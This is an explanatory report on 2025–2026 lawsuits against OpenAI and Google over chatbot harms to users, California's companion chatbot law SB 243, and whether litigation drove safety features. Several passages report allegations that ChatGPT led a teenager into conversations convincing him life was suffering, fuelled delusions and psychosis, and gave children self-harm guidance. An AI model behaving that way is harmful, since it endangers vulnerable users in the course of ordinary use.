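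Most of the California suits against OpenAI are now in one proceeding, called ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 cases from four counties so that a single judge could manage them. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all the cases, including theirs, until the court assigned a judge to the group. During the pause, OpenAI could not challenge the complaints, and the families could not ask the court to make OpenAI hand over documents.

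By the time Carrier sued on 11 June, the proceeding had grown to include 18 similar suits, by her lawyers' count. In July, Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reported another San Francisco suit, apparently by Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt.

Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more lawsuits on 16 October and expected them to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His family alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT caused their psychosis and say they are recovering.

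Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI on 1 June (*Complaint*, 2026), in what The Straits Times described as the first suit against the company by an American state. Florida accuses OpenAI of harming children, including by offering guidance on self-harm.

The suits against Google are separate. The Gavalas suit is in federal court in San Jose, where the judge scheduled a first case conference for 2 June. Emma's lawyers filed hers in Santa Clara County Superior Court, a California state court, on 4 November, according to EdTech Law Center.

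Neither the Raine nor the Gavalas case appears to have produced a ruling on liability or a trial date by early December. The rulings so far have been procedural. In April, for example, a federal judge let the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself continue its case against OpenAI, although the mother's estate was already suing in state court (Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*).

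### California's companion chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state. As enacted, it requires these operators to:

- make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled;
- maintain a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service;
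- publish details of that protocol on their website;
- warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

Operators have extra duties when they know a user is a minor. They must tell the minor that the chatbot is AI. During a continuing conversation, they must also remind the minor at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

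From July 2027, operators must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention every year. They must state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

Someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Adam Raine and Jonathan Gavalas both died before the law took effect, so their families have to rely on older law.

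The statute doesn't require age verification, human review, alerts to parents or outside audits. A company could therefore comply without doing most of what the Raines want.

Several other states have related laws. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they are not talking to a human. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies can do with users' health information. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care. Illinois bars companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional.

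### Is a general assistant a companion chatbot?

California law defines a companion chatbot partly by what it can do, not only by how a company advertises it. The chatbot must give adaptive, humanlike responses and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance.

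ChatGPT seems to fit much of this definition. It can remember earlier conversations, and OpenAI acknowledges that some users become emotionally attached to it. People also use it for far more than work. The Gemini app is similar in these respects. Jonathan Gavalas's chats, as his father describes them, were a relationship to him.

OpenAI and Google could answer that almost any fluent chatbot can meet someone's social needs, and that legislators who wanted to regulate every assistant would not have written a law about companions. The objection is reasonable, but the word "only" in the exclusion weakens it, because an assistant that both drafts emails and comforts a lonely user isn't used only for productivity.

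The Emma case will be a harder test because she used AI Mode in Google Search, not the Gemini app. Google could argue that AI Mode is a research tool and that thousands of messages show heavy use rather than a relationship. Her lawyers could point to Common Sense Media's tests, in which AI Mode invited a child to confide in it.

Even if the court decides that the law covers AI Mode, Emma's family still has to prove that Google broke the law and that the violation harmed her. A hotline referral might not clear Google, since the protocol also has to prevent content about suicide. The extra duties for minors would depend on whether Google knew her age, which may be easier to show for a school account than for someone using Search without signing in.

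If a court rules that the law covers Gemini or AI Mode, Google would have to publish details of how it handles suicidal users and report how many referrals it makes, neither of which it did in its April announcement.

### Did the lawsuits cause the features?

The table sets the main suits beside the features.

| Date | Lawsuits | Features and announcements |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | – |
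| August 2025 | Raine | OpenAI releases GPT-5, then announces planned parental controls on the day of the suit |
| September 2025 | – | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | – |
| January 2026 | – | OpenAI adds age prediction |
| February 2026 | Court coordinates 12 cases | OpenAI promises Trusted Contact |
| March 2026 | Gavalas | – |
| April 2026 | – | Google announces the one-touch interface |
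| May 2026 | – | OpenAI launches Trusted Contact and safety summaries |
| June and July 2026 | Florida, Carrier and Lines | – |
| August 2026 | – | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Habib, Hill and Works | – |
| November 2026 | Emma | Google plans to turn off its AI tools by default for schools |

The timing makes it plausible that the lawsuits influenced when the companies acted. OpenAI said in August 2025 that recent tragedies had led it to publish sooner than planned, and it introduced parental controls within about a month. KQED described Google's features as arriving "on the heels of" lawsuits.

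But the order of events can't show that a feature exists only because of a lawsuit. OpenAI had been training its models to handle self-harm since 2023 and released GPT-5 before the Raines sued. It probably also started on parental controls before the suit, since a month is a short time to build them from nothing. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation".

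Google has a similar argument, because Gemini already had a crisis module when Gavalas sued, and the company says the April update was unrelated. But Google had been a defendant in the Character.AI case since October 2024. Without a launch date for the older module, it isn't clear whether Google built it before facing any chatbot lawsuit.

Both companies had other reasons to act. California legislators introduced their bill in January 2025, before Adam Raine died. Any company that expected the law to cover its chatbot needed a crisis protocol by January 2026. Journalists and researchers were also reporting harm to users.

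Judging by the features, the lawsuits seem to have had limited influence. OpenAI has introduced weaker versions of several measures the Raines want. For example, its parental controls are optional, and it estimates users' ages instead of requiring verification. The Raines, Gavalas and Carrier all seek a rule that ends every conversation about self-harm, but neither company has adopted one.

Internal planning documents would be better evidence than dates. If the cases proceed, the families' lawyers can ask for records showing when each company began work on a feature, who proposed it and whether anyone delayed it. The records could also show that a company had a feature ready before a death and chose not to release it, which would be more damaging than rushing to release one after a lawsuit.
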